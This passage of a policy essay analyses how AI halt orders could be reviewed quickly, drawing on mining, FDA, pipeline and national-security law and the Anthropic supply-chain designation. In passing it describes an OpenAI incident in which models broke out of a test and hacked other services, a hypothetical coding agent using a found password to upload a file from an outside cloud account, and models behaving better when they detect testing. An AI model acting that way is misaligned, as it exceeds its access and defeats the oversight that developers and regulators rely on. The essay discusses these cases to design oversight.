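Mine judges can hear applications for temporary relief without the commissioners, as long as there are enough judges. A lawyer with cases before the dismissed judge told Bloomberg Government that he did not know the status of those cases or whom to call. The last time the commission had too few judges for its caseload, pending cases grew from about 1,400 in the early 2000s to more than 17,500 in 2010, and the backlog took roughly four years to reduce.

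At the commission that hears workplace safety cases, any single commissioner can take up a judge's decision for review, according to Mondaq. If the commission lacks a quorum, the case then sits undecided until it has one. If nobody takes up the decision within thirty days, it becomes final and the loser can go to court. So when a board lacks a quorum, the recipient of an order may be better off if no member takes up its case.

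A five-day deadline is therefore reliable only if one person can issue the ruling alone. If the statute requires a ruling from the full board and the board has no quorum, the default for a missed deadline will decide every case. Congress should have one duty judge make the interim ruling, with named substitutes and technical experts on call, and the ruling should take effect without a board vote. If a later stage requires the board, either side should be able to go straight to court whenever the board cannot act.

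### Evidence on the developer's computers

A mine inspector can go and look at the roof, but most of the evidence about an AI model, including the weights, the training records and the logs of what the model did, is on the developer's computers. A reviewer may also need to see the developer's private tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a risk report by Anthropic, says the report relied heavily on evidence the company had not published, such as internal test suites and a staff survey.

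METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, later got unusually good access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at the company, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Most halts would raise much narrower questions. Still, if eleven weeks with a cooperative company leave a range that wide, a reviewer with five days and a company fighting the order cannot expect a firm answer to a similar question.

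METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. METR had seen the redacted evidence, but its readers could not. A reviewer of AI halts would face the same problem when writing her reasons. If she left out the decisive evidence, other developers could not learn what leads to a halt, and outsiders could not tell whether she was right.

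She should not have to work from a public version herself. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. For transparency reports generally, Khan suggests that developers file a confidential unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone rule on contested redactions. If developers had to do this routinely, the regulator would already have part of the file when a halt began.

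Putting the burden of going forward on an AI company is fairer than putting it on a pilot or a small mine, because the company holds so much of the evidence and can produce its logs overnight. But the company can also choose which logs to produce, so the reviewer needs the power to demand the complete set and to infer that anything missing without a good reason would have hurt the company's case. The burden should move to the regulator when the order rests on the government's own test, because the government then has the prompts and outputs.

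### What a reviewer can settle in a week

A reviewer can rule quickly on some disputes about AI. She can usually identify the tested model by comparing a digital fingerprint of its weights with the developer's records. She can establish from the logs that an agent opened a certain file at 2:14 in the morning. She can also check, without running the model, whether the regulator's finding follows from the facts it states. METR (2026) did this kind of check on Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with the sample size and question framing of a staff survey.

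She cannot determine in a week whether the model is dangerous, because that depends on how often it would behave badly in untested situations. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. Experts may also interpret the same file differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

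A retest may not help much, even if there is time for one. Advanced models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. So if a developer reruns the alarming test during the halt and gets a clean result, the reviewer should treat it as weak evidence of safety. But a model that detects a test may still behave normally, so the regulator can't dismiss every favourable result for this reason. Logs from real use are better evidence, where they exist.

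### Hearing secret evidence quickly

The developer's secrets are fairly easy to handle. The developer already knows them, so a closed session with an order not to disclose what was said protects them from rivals. The main drawback is that nobody outside the session can check the ruling. The reviewer can partly address this by publishing a short version of the ruling within a few days, but outside experts will often still lack the detail they need to spot a mistake.

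The government's secrets are harder to handle, because the developer may not know what it has to answer. Suppose the order rests on an intelligence report that a foreign group used the model to design a pathogen. US courts can let a lawyer with a security clearance read such a report in a secure room, as they did for lawyers representing detainees at Guantánamo Bay. But the lawyer cannot discuss the report with the client, and so could not ask the company's biologists whether the claim makes scientific sense. Giving security clearances to a few of the developer's technical staff in advance would help more than giving them to its lawyers.

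Security clearances usually take months, and the executive branch decides who gets them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had represented Hillary Clinton's campaign. A federal judge struck the order down two months later. A developer whose lawyers lost their clearances on the second day of a halt could not wait that long. The law should keep clearances granted for halt cases in force until the case ends, unless the reviewer agrees to withdraw them.

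British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent a party excluded from closed hearings. After seeing the secret material, an advocate generally needs the court's permission to communicate with that party. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A special advocate for AI cases could be on the duty roster from the start, but would still need help from a technical expert.

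A US appeals court took a simpler approach in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), after the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The court held that the company was entitled to see and rebut the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. This approach is quick, but it doesn't help if all the important evidence is classified. When it is, the reviewer could read the classified evidence and approve a summary that the developer can answer. Agencies and courts can spend weeks arguing over such summaries, so the regulator should have to write one before it issues the halt.

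The best protection is to rely on as little secret evidence as possible. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok without considering the classified evidence that the government had withheld from the company's lawyers. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had not considered it. A regulator that can justify a halt from the developer's own logs will probably get a faster ruling that is harder to overturn.

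### Three interim tests on one disputed report

Suppose a developer called Orvane uses an unreleased model internally as a coding agent. One Saturday night the agent finds a password to an outside cloud account, logs in and uploads a three-gigabyte file. In its report, the regulator says the agent was trying to copy itself out of the company's control, and on Monday it halts all internal use of the model. Orvane answers that an engineer had told the agent to finish a job using any available account, and that the file contained test data. It adds that the model's weights take up several hundred gigabytes, but the regulator replies that the file could have been the first piece of them.

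The reviewer could apply the aviation test, the nuclear test or the first part of the mining test.

| Interim test | What the reviewer decides | Likely ruling | Mistake to fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts assumed | Would lifting the halt be dangerous if the report is right? | The halt stays, unless Orvane has contained the model | A false report keeps the halt in force |
| Adequate evidence | Would a cautious person have grounds to believe the report? | The halt probably stays | Orvane has the better evidence but not conclusive evidence |
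| Likelihood of success | Will Orvane probably win the full case? | Orvane has a real chance | A sound halt ends because Orvane chose what to show |

If the reviewer must assume the alleged facts are true, she cannot consider the engineer's instruction or what was in the file. Orvane can win only by showing that the model would be safe even if it had tried to escape, for instance because the company has changed the passwords and cut the model's internet access. The reviewer could decide that in a day or two. This test helps a developer with a good containment plan, but it is nearly useless to one whose engineer simply gave a careless instruction.

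The regulator could probably meet the adequate evidence test with the upload log and an investigator's sworn statement. Orvane's engineer could contradict the statement, but the reviewer would not decide which of them to believe. Orvane would do better with a document that disproves the report, such as an intact copy of the file showing that it contains only test data. The regulator could then no longer say that the file held part of the weights, though it might still argue that the agent had been testing a way out.

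The likelihood of success test gives Orvane its best chance, because the reviewer can hear the engineer and look at her message to the agent. It also takes the longest. The test best protects an innocent company, but it is also the easiest for a dishonest one to abuse, because in the first week the reviewer will have mostly the evidence that the developer provided. If the regulator was right, and a log that Orvane has not handed over shows a second upload, the reviewer could wrongly side with Orvane. Adding the mining law's strict safety condition would prevent that mistake, but it would also block nearly every honest developer.

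Adequate evidence is probably the best of these tests for the first ruling on an AI halt, with two changes. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence supports the halt on the day she rules, taking into account any repair or withdrawn test result. She should also be free to reject any allegation that a reliable record disproves, even if an official has sworn to it. The regulator should have the burden of persuasion on both points. In Orvane's case, the reviewer would open the file, read the engineer's message and check that the logs were complete. If this evidence cleared the model, she would lift the halt that week. If real doubt remained, the halt would stay in force, and the regulator would later have to show that its account was probably true.

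## Choosing what happens to the halt while review is pending

If challenging an AI halt order automatically suspended it, developers would probably file challenges within the hour, since a challenge can be as short as a pilot's one-page letter. British workplace safety law avoids this problem by treating two kinds of order differently. An appeal against an improvement notice, which sets a date for fixing a fault, suspends the notice until the appeal ends. An appeal against a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work, suspends it only if the employer asks and the tribunal agrees. An AI statute could likewise let a challenge automatically suspend an order to add a safeguard by next month, but not an order to halt.

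### Paused training and published weights

The main reason for this difference is that some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so after a mistaken halt a developer can restart from the last copy. It will have lost time, money on idle chips and perhaps its lead over a rival. But if a mistaken stay lets the developer publish the weights, nobody can retrieve every copy.

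Large developers can survive a pause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks in response. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it halted training again that September. But OpenAI chose when to stop and what to exempt. A start-up with one model and two months of cash might not survive a two-week pause.

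The July incident, in which OpenAI's models hacked other companies from inside a test, also shows that a training run can do irreversible harm even if its weights are saved. A halt on training can prevent that harm.

A model that runs only on its developer's servers falls in between. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A similar switch on customer access could let a regulator quickly reimpose a halt that a reviewer had lifted by mistake, though it could not undo any misuse in the meantime.

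The argument for keeping a halt in force during review is weakest when hospitals or utilities depend on the model, because the halt itself can then do permanent harm. For example, if a hospital pharmacy uses a model to catch dangerous drug combinations, a halt at midnight removes that check. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the general worry about businesses that rely on a halted model. An automatic stay would protect the pharmacy's patients, but it would also restore access for every other customer. It would be better to exempt named critical users for a few days while they move to a backup, provided their use does not involve the danger that prompted the halt.

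The federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA, must consider this kind of harm before it issues an emergency order. Morgan Lewis' *PHMSA Implements Authority to Issue Emergency Orders* lists pipeline owners' ability to maintain reliable service among the required factors. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act mentions disruption to critical infrastructure only as something to consider when writing the rules on shutdown controls. The U.S. House text doesn't require the Secretary to ask who will lose service before issuing an order. The developer must tell its users about the order, as far as practicable, but the users can't ask for an exemption. A drafter should let them ask, since a hospital that uses the model knows better than the developer what happens when the model stops.

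### If the reviewer misses the deadline

In one section of the U.S. Code, Congress ends some detention orders if the agency misses its deadline to rule on an appeal, and leaves others in force. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can detain food, drugs, medical devices and tobacco products that it has reason to believe are adulterated or misbranded. The detention can last 20 days, or 30 if the agency needs longer to prepare a court case. The owner can appeal, and the agency then has five days to rule. Under section 334(h) of Title 21, an order detaining food "is deemed to be terminated" if the agency does not offer a hearing and rule in that time. Section 334(g), which covers the other products, sets the same deadline but has no such clause, so a missed deadline does not release them.

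The five days start when the owner appeals, not when the order is issued. If nobody appeals, the food can be held for the full 20 or 30 days without anyone confirming the order. FDA's *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (2004) gives owners of perishable food two calendar days after receiving the order to appeal, and other owners ten. The lettuce owner who appeals therefore has a ruling by day 7, while an owner of canned soup who takes all ten days to appeal might wait until day 15.

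The risk of losing the order seems to make the agency prepare early. In its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), FDA tells staff to start preparing for an appeal when they decide to detain the food. As soon as they issue the order, headquarters names a presiding officer, generally a director from a different division, and a separate team of lawyers advises that officer. Any hearing takes place within two days of the appeal. The manual describes what should happen but does not show how often officers meet the deadline.

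This default also has drawbacks. On the fifth afternoon, an officer with doubts may confirm a weak order to avoid releasing the food by default. The agency can also end the appeal by suing to seize the food, though that at least puts the dispute before a judge. The owner has a reason to waste the officer's time. An AI developer could do this effectively by delivering four million lines of logs on a Friday evening and demanding a hearing.

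If the order stays in force when the agency doesn't respond, the agency has little reason to respond. Lieu's bill treats silence as a refusal, so the Secretary can avoid giving written reasons that a court might find unconvincing. The developer may accept restrictions it could have defeated, just to resume operations.

Whether an order should lapse or stay in force when the reviewer misses the deadline depends partly on who the reviewer is. The FDA both issues the detention order and decides the appeal, so it is fair for the order to lapse if the FDA is late. If a separate board reviews an AI halt, a lapse would punish the regulator and the public for the board's delay. Even if the regulator had done everything right, it could lose a sound halt because a judge fell ill.

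The Transportation Department's hazardous materials rules take a middle course. According to J. J. Keller's *Petitions for review of emergency orders*, an order ends if nobody has decided the petition within 30 days, unless the official who issued it finds in writing that the hazard still exists. Bracewell's *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool* describes the same rule for pipelines. It is useful that the official has to look at the danger again, but she is judging her own order, and under the hazardous materials rule the extension lasts until the petition is decided, however long that takes.

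For an AI halt order, if the reviewer missed the deadline, the case could go to a substitute reviewer for two more days. If the substitute also missed the deadline, the halt on training and internal use would end unless the regulator swore in a statement that the danger continued. The sworn statement could extend the halt once, for a week. A ban on publishing the weights would continue until the order's fixed expiry date. To discourage stalling, the clock would stop while the developer withheld records the reviewer had requested.

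### What can continue under a halt

Much of the harm from a mistaken halt comes from stopping activities that were never dangerous. The hazardous materials rules require an emergency order to "be limited to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard", according to J. J. Keller's *Emergency orders*. A reviewer with the power to modify a halt can apply the same test in an interim ruling.

OpenAI's summer pause is an example of a partial halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked whether each type of job could resume. By August 18 the largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and evaluations continued,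 partly to test the new safeguards. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

A reviewer could set conditions like these:

| Activity | Condition | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the weights and logs | Sealed copies that nobody runs | Compare digital fingerprints of the files |
| Security fixes | Only on systems that store or contain the model | Inspect a record of every change |
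| Safety tests | An isolated copy, with an outside observer | Check network records and test logs |
| Smaller experiments | A cap on total computing power | Check the chip usage records |
| Serving an earlier model | Evidence that it lacks the fault | Run the test that led to the halt |

The cap on experiments has to cover all of them together, or the developer could split one large run into many small ones. An earlier model needs its own check, because it may have the same fault as its successor. Security fixes should not have to wait for the ruling, since someone can steal a halted model as easily as a running one.

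The FDA's rules for detained food could be adapted to keep a halted model's weights safe. An owner can get permission to move detained food to preserve it, store it securely or destroy it, but the food stays under detention throughout. Either the FDA supervises the move or the owner must report the new location immediately. Under a similar rule, a developer could move halted weights to safer storage but still not be allowed to run them.

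Someone also has to check that the developer obeys. Under Lieu's bill, the developer confirms that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary then verifies this through an audit, the model's operating records, an inspection or another forensic review. That may be enough for a complete shutdown. Partial relief needs more continuous checking, because an engineer can end a test's isolation by opening a network connection. An outside assessor with live access to the usage records could report a breach to both the regulator and the reviewer.

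The conditions have to be specific enough for that assessor to apply. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon. That is a reasonable promise from a company, but as a legal condition it would let the developer decide when to resume. A reviewer could instead adapt one of OpenAI's August rules, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Such a condition would add a computing burden, since OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

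The reviewer could also ask for a written safety argument before a large run resumes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company concedes that it will be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A reviewer should therefore check the document against the logs.

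### Whether a win should wait for a second look

After a reviewer lifts a halt, the regulator may want someone else to check the ruling before it takes effect. Nuclear licensees have to wait for the Commission, which has no time limit. Under the food rules, by contrast, the FDA must release the food if the presiding officer ends a detention, according to FindLaw's *When does FDA have to issue a decision on an appeal?* Another provision, reproduced by J. J. Keller, gives neither side a right to ask the FDA's commissioner for reconsideration or a stay.

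The case for a delay is strongest when the developer would otherwise publish the weights on the afternoon of the first ruling. One reviewer working quickly can misread a log, and a second reviewer could not undo the mistake once the weights were public. But a delay can also leave the first ruling with no practical effect. If the developer wins on day 7 and then has to wait 30 days for another body to agree, only the second decision matters to it. The regulator would have a strong incentive to ask for a second decision every time, and the first reviewer might take less care, knowing that her ruling changed nothing by itself.

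A short delay that ends automatically would meet most of this objection. The regulator could have 48 hours to persuade a second reviewer to keep the halt in place. If the reviewer did not act in that time, the developer's win would take effect. The default should favour the developer at this stage because an independent person has already found against the regulator. If the second reviewer did continue the halt, she would have to give reasons and make a final decision within a few more days.

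Even a 48-hour delay is unnecessary for activities that the regulator can quickly stop again. The reviewer could let an isolated training run resume immediately and delay only the publication of weights. She could also catch simple mistakes by inviting comments on a draft ruling, as the FDA's presiding officers do. They circulate a proposed decision by noon on the fifth day, allow four hours for comments and issue the final decision that evening.

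### Fines that grow during the review

A developer that obeys a halt while challenging it owes no fine for the challenge. Daily fines deter sound challenges mainly when a developer must disobey the order to get a hearing, or when it is unclear what the order covers.

Suppose a halt applies to a model and "systems derived from it", and the developer's spam filter learned partly from that model's outputs, but the developer thinks the order doesn't cover the filter. At the $20 million a day in Lieu's bill, keeping the filter running through a week of review could cost the developer $140 million if it is wrong, and sixty days could cost $1.2 billion. It will probably switch off the filter even if its lawyers expect to win. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary to consider good faith when setting a fine, and it excuses minor violations that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.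 Even with these provisions, the company would not know while review is pending whether it can keep the filter running.

In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a state could not enforce its railroad rates with penalties so severe that nobody would dare to challenge the rates in court. But in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the daily fines in the Superfund pollution law against a challenge by General Electric. Under that law, a company owes the fines only if a court finds that the company willfully refused to obey an order without sufficient cause.

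The regulator's reply is that the fines make developers obey the halt. A developer earning $50 million a day from a model could pay $20 million a day in fines and still gain by ignoring the order. Cancelling the fines whenever a reviewer overturns the order would also be risky, because a developer that expected to win would ignore the halt. The law could instead keep the fines for knowing defiance, even if the order is later overturned, and suspend them during a genuine dispute about what the order covers. To qualify for the suspension, the developer would have to disclose the disputed use and ask the reviewer for a ruling before the regulator discovered that use.

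### Withdrawing the order before the ruling

An agency that expects to lose can withdraw its order just before the ruling. The developer can then use its model again but gets no decision on whether the halt was justified, and the agency can issue a similar order soon afterward. M-Class Mining's case shows how hard it can be to get a lasting decision on an order that has ended.

Withdrawal can also be a sensible settlement. In Employment Tribunals' *Mr L Griffiths and Others v Northampton Borough Council* (2020), two men and a company appealed against British prohibition notices. The tribunal cancelled the men's notices by consent and made no order for costs, while the company's appeal went to a decision and failed. Nothing in that outcome suggests the council was avoiding a ruling, but a developer who settled on the same terms after a two-week halt would have to pay its own legal costs.

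The law should discourage agencies from withdrawing a halt order and then issuing a new one. Congress could require new evidence for a second halt on the same facts and count the days of the first halt towards the second one's time limit. If the agency amended an order during the review, the order would stay before the same reviewer, with the original deadline. Punishing every withdrawal would do harm, because an agency that discovers its own mistake can end a halt faster than any reviewer.

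The developer should also be able to ask for a ruling after the agency withdraws a halt. To give the agency a reason to withdraw early, that right could begin only once the agency has handed over its evidence. If the agency withdrew after that point and the reviewer found that the halt had lacked adequate evidence from the start, the agency could have to pay the developer's legal costs.

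## Court review after the agency stage

A developer that can't get a halt lifted inside the agency can sue in federal court. However, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how US agencies act and how courts review them, normally allows suits only against final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

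An immediately effective order can be final even if the agency is still willing to discuss it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land it considered a protected wetland, with fines that could reach $75,000 a day. The agency invited the couple to discuss the order informally and argued that they could not sue until it took them to court. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the order was final and that the couple could challenge it without waiting for the agency to sue.

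Exhaustion is the related rule that a party must use the agency's internal appeals before suing. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a party suing under the APA can skip an internal appeal unless a statute requires it, or the agency's rules require it and suspend the decision during the appeal. So an AI regulator that keeps its halt in force during an internal appeal can't use its own rules to make the developer finish that appeal before suing. Congress can require this by statute, as the FRONTIER Act would.

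Asking the agency to reconsider can also delay court review. In *Clifton Power v. FERC* (2002), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a company's petition as premature because its request for rehearing was still pending at the agency. A statute on AI halts should make the order final on service, whether or not the developer asks for reconsideration.

### A trial judge or three appeals judges

Some statutes send challenges directly to a court of appeals, where three judges work from the agency's record and hear no witnesses. Without such a provision, the developer sues in a district court, where a single judge can act within hours and take sworn statements or testimony. The loser can then appeal.

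Direct review in an appeals court isn't necessarily quick. Performance Coal waited almost ten months for the D.C. Circuit to decide whether it could apply for temporary relief. The appeals courts' rules also normally require a party to ask the agency for a stay first, unless that is impracticable. A developer halted at midnight could probably show that asking the agency first is impracticable, but a drafter could remove the requirement.

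### When a court will suspend an order

In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man from Cameroon asked a court to delay his deportation while it reviewed his case. The Supreme Court told judges to consider four factors:

1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that he is likely to win;
2. whether he will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
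4. where the public interest lies.

The first two factors matter most, and the last two merge when the government is the opposing party. The Court also held that deportation is not automatically irreparable, because a deported person who later wins can return. A developer therefore needs evidence that a halt will cause losses a later win won't reverse, such as customers signing with a rival.

Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone an agency action, with conditions, "to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury." That wording would let a judge suspend only part of an AI halt order. Judges generally apply the *Nken* factors to these requests too.

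A district judge who can't decide that quickly can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes on the day of the request. If she issues it without hearing the other side, it lasts at most 14 days. She can extend it once for the same period, or for longer if the other side agrees. She considers roughly the same factors, but with less evidence.

An administrative stay is shorter still. It suspends an order or ruling for a few days while judges read the papers, without taking a view on who is right. In *United States v. Texas* (2024), Justice Barrett wrote that it should last no longer than judges need to decide the request for a stay pending appeal. Because it often suspends a lower court's ruling, a developer that has just won an injunction against a halt order may still be shut down while the stay lasts.

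### Who decides what "imminent" means

Courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a halt law requires an "imminent" risk, the regulator's view that six months counts as imminent may inform the court but doesn't bind it. Congress can still expressly leave a question to the agency's discretion.

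After *Loper Bright*, judges still have less freedom to overrule an agency on facts and predictions than on the meaning of a statute. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A regulator's forecast that a model will help someone build a weapon is that sort of prediction. A developer will therefore usually do better to argue that the order falls outside the statute, or that the regulator ignored evidence, than that the model is safe.

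### The Anthropic designation

In 2026, a dispute between the US government and Anthropic tested how fast courts can review an urgent order against an AI company. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On March 4, Anthropic received formal notices designating it a supply-chain risk, effective immediately.

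The designation took effect before any hearing, and the department justified it by predicting what an AI company might do with its model. It was not a halt order, since Anthropic could still train its models and sell them to everyone else.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Challenges under section 4713 of Title 41 can go only to the D.C. Circuit, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. Section 3252 of Title 10 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation under that section, and the two announcements of February 27, in a California district court. The dates are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

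| Date in 2026 | Day | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 27 | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the bans | |
| March 4 | 5 | Anthropic receives the designation | Anthropic receives the designation |
| March 9 | 10 | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| March 11 | 12 | | Anthropic asks for an emergency stay |
| March 26 | 27 | Judge grants a preliminary injunction | |
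| April 2 | 34 | Government appeals | |
| April 8 | 40 | | Judges deny the stay but speed up the case |
| May 19 | 81 | | Oral argument |
| August 27 | 181 | Judge rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| September 25 | 210 | | Judges rule for the government, 2–1 |
| October 13 | 228 | | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The California injunction came 17 days after Anthropic sued. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-March-26-2026* (2026), Judge Rita Lin suspended it for seven days so that the government could ask an appeals court for an emergency stay. The injunction would therefore have no effect until 24 days after Anthropic sued. The government appealed on the seventh day but never asked for an emergency stay. When it requested another seven days in August, Lin refused because the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

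The court in Washington took 28 days to decide the emergency motion. The judges gave the government six days to respond and Anthropic four to reply, then took 16 more to rule. Anthropic also had to write its motion without the department's reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the written determination only on March 19, the day the government's response was due.

### Why the two courts disagreed

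The government argued that the military could not depend on a supplier it didn't trust. In a four-page risk memo, the department warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The department also complained that the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press and had questioned a military use of its technology.

Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, and that the government was punishing it for criticism. By the summer the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that tests would miss. Lin replied that the department tests every version and decides when to install it, so the concern was not urgent. She also noted that the official who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic two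 days later to say they were "very close" to a contract.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had retaliated against protected speech. It also held that without a real emergency, Anthropic should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing before the designation. A reply would have helped, because the department had misunderstood how the technology worked and Anthropic could have corrected the mistake. An AI regulator could easily make a similar one. An agency that allows a model to run for six more months, as the government did with Claude, will also struggle to explain why it couldn't wait a week for a reply.

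The D.C. Circuit (2026) denied the stay without deciding who was likely to win. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm, since the company had no way to recover its losses from the government. But it called this "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and gave more weight to the military's choice of suppliers during an armed conflict. The judges quoted CEO Dario Amodei's public assurance that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected. A developer under a halt order will also want to reassure its customers, and the regulator will probably quote those reassurances in court.

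I would not infer much from that result about AI halts. A halt on a company's main model could cost it far more than losing a group of government customers, and the court would not be telling the military whose software to use. But the regulator would be alleging a danger to the public, and a judge who has not yet examined the evidence may be just as reluctant to take that risk.

At the May argument, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's distrust might be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two formed the majority in September. They interpreted the statute themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, and concluded that a company can "manipulate" a system without any bad motive. They deferred more to the department on the risk. Judge Katsas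 concluded that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion by deception. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that ordinary licence terms could count as a security risk under the majority's reading.

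The two courts conflict partly because they applied different definitions. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do, while section 4713 covers "any person". Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. The request was undecided when he wrote on November 20.

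### What a drafter can learn from the delays

Anthropic's win in California left the second designation in force. After the injunction, A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warned contractors that they still had obligations under section 4713. If an AI regulator can halt a model under two laws, Congress should send challenges under both laws to the same court.

The Washington case also took longer because agency and court review overlapped. Anthropic had asked the department to reconsider and received the department's answer by June 4, after the oral argument. The judges then added a second petition to the first and ordered more briefs, the last of which arrived on August 3. The statute also left it unclear whether the judges could grant a stay. The government said they could not, and the judges avoided the question by denying one. A halt law should state clearly whether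 the court can grant a stay.

In the California case, Lin held that Hegseth's social media post was final because it demanded immediate compliance. But one of Anthropic's claims failed against five agencies because she could not tell whether they had finished deciding. One of them, the Department of Veterans Affairs, had suspended access to Claude "until further guidance". An AI regulator could use similar wording to stop a model and argue that it had not yet made a final decision for a court to review, so the statute should treat any instruction to stop as an order.

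A developer may win in court and still be subject to the halt, because a court that finds only a procedural mistake can return the order to the agency and leave it in force while the agency tries again. As Lin noted, the D.C. Circuit did this in August with the government's listing of Hesai as a Chinese military company. She cancelled Anthropic's designation because the errors in it were more serious. A statute on AI halts could end the order unless the agency corrects the mistake within a few days.

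*X.AI v. Bonta* is a more ordinary example. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued California at the end of December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law took effect on January 1, and xAI had to comply while it waited for a ruling. After about two months, in March, a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, finding only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That pace may be tolerable for a disclosure rule but would be too slow for most halts.

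### Whether releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment could give developers a right to faster review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long. It held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then decide promptly.

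*United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) set specific time limits for customs seizures of allegedly obscene material. The government had 14 days to start a court case, which then had to finish within 60 days. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, both July bills would be hard to defend, because Lieu's bill leaves it to the developer to go to court and the FRONTIER Act can delay court review for 45 days.

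The argument that it does apply starts with computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Developers often publish a model's weights alongside a research paper, and other researchers study and modify them. The model's answers are also mostly words that people want to read. A regulator that blocks a release because the model explains how to make a pathogen is objecting to the content of those words.

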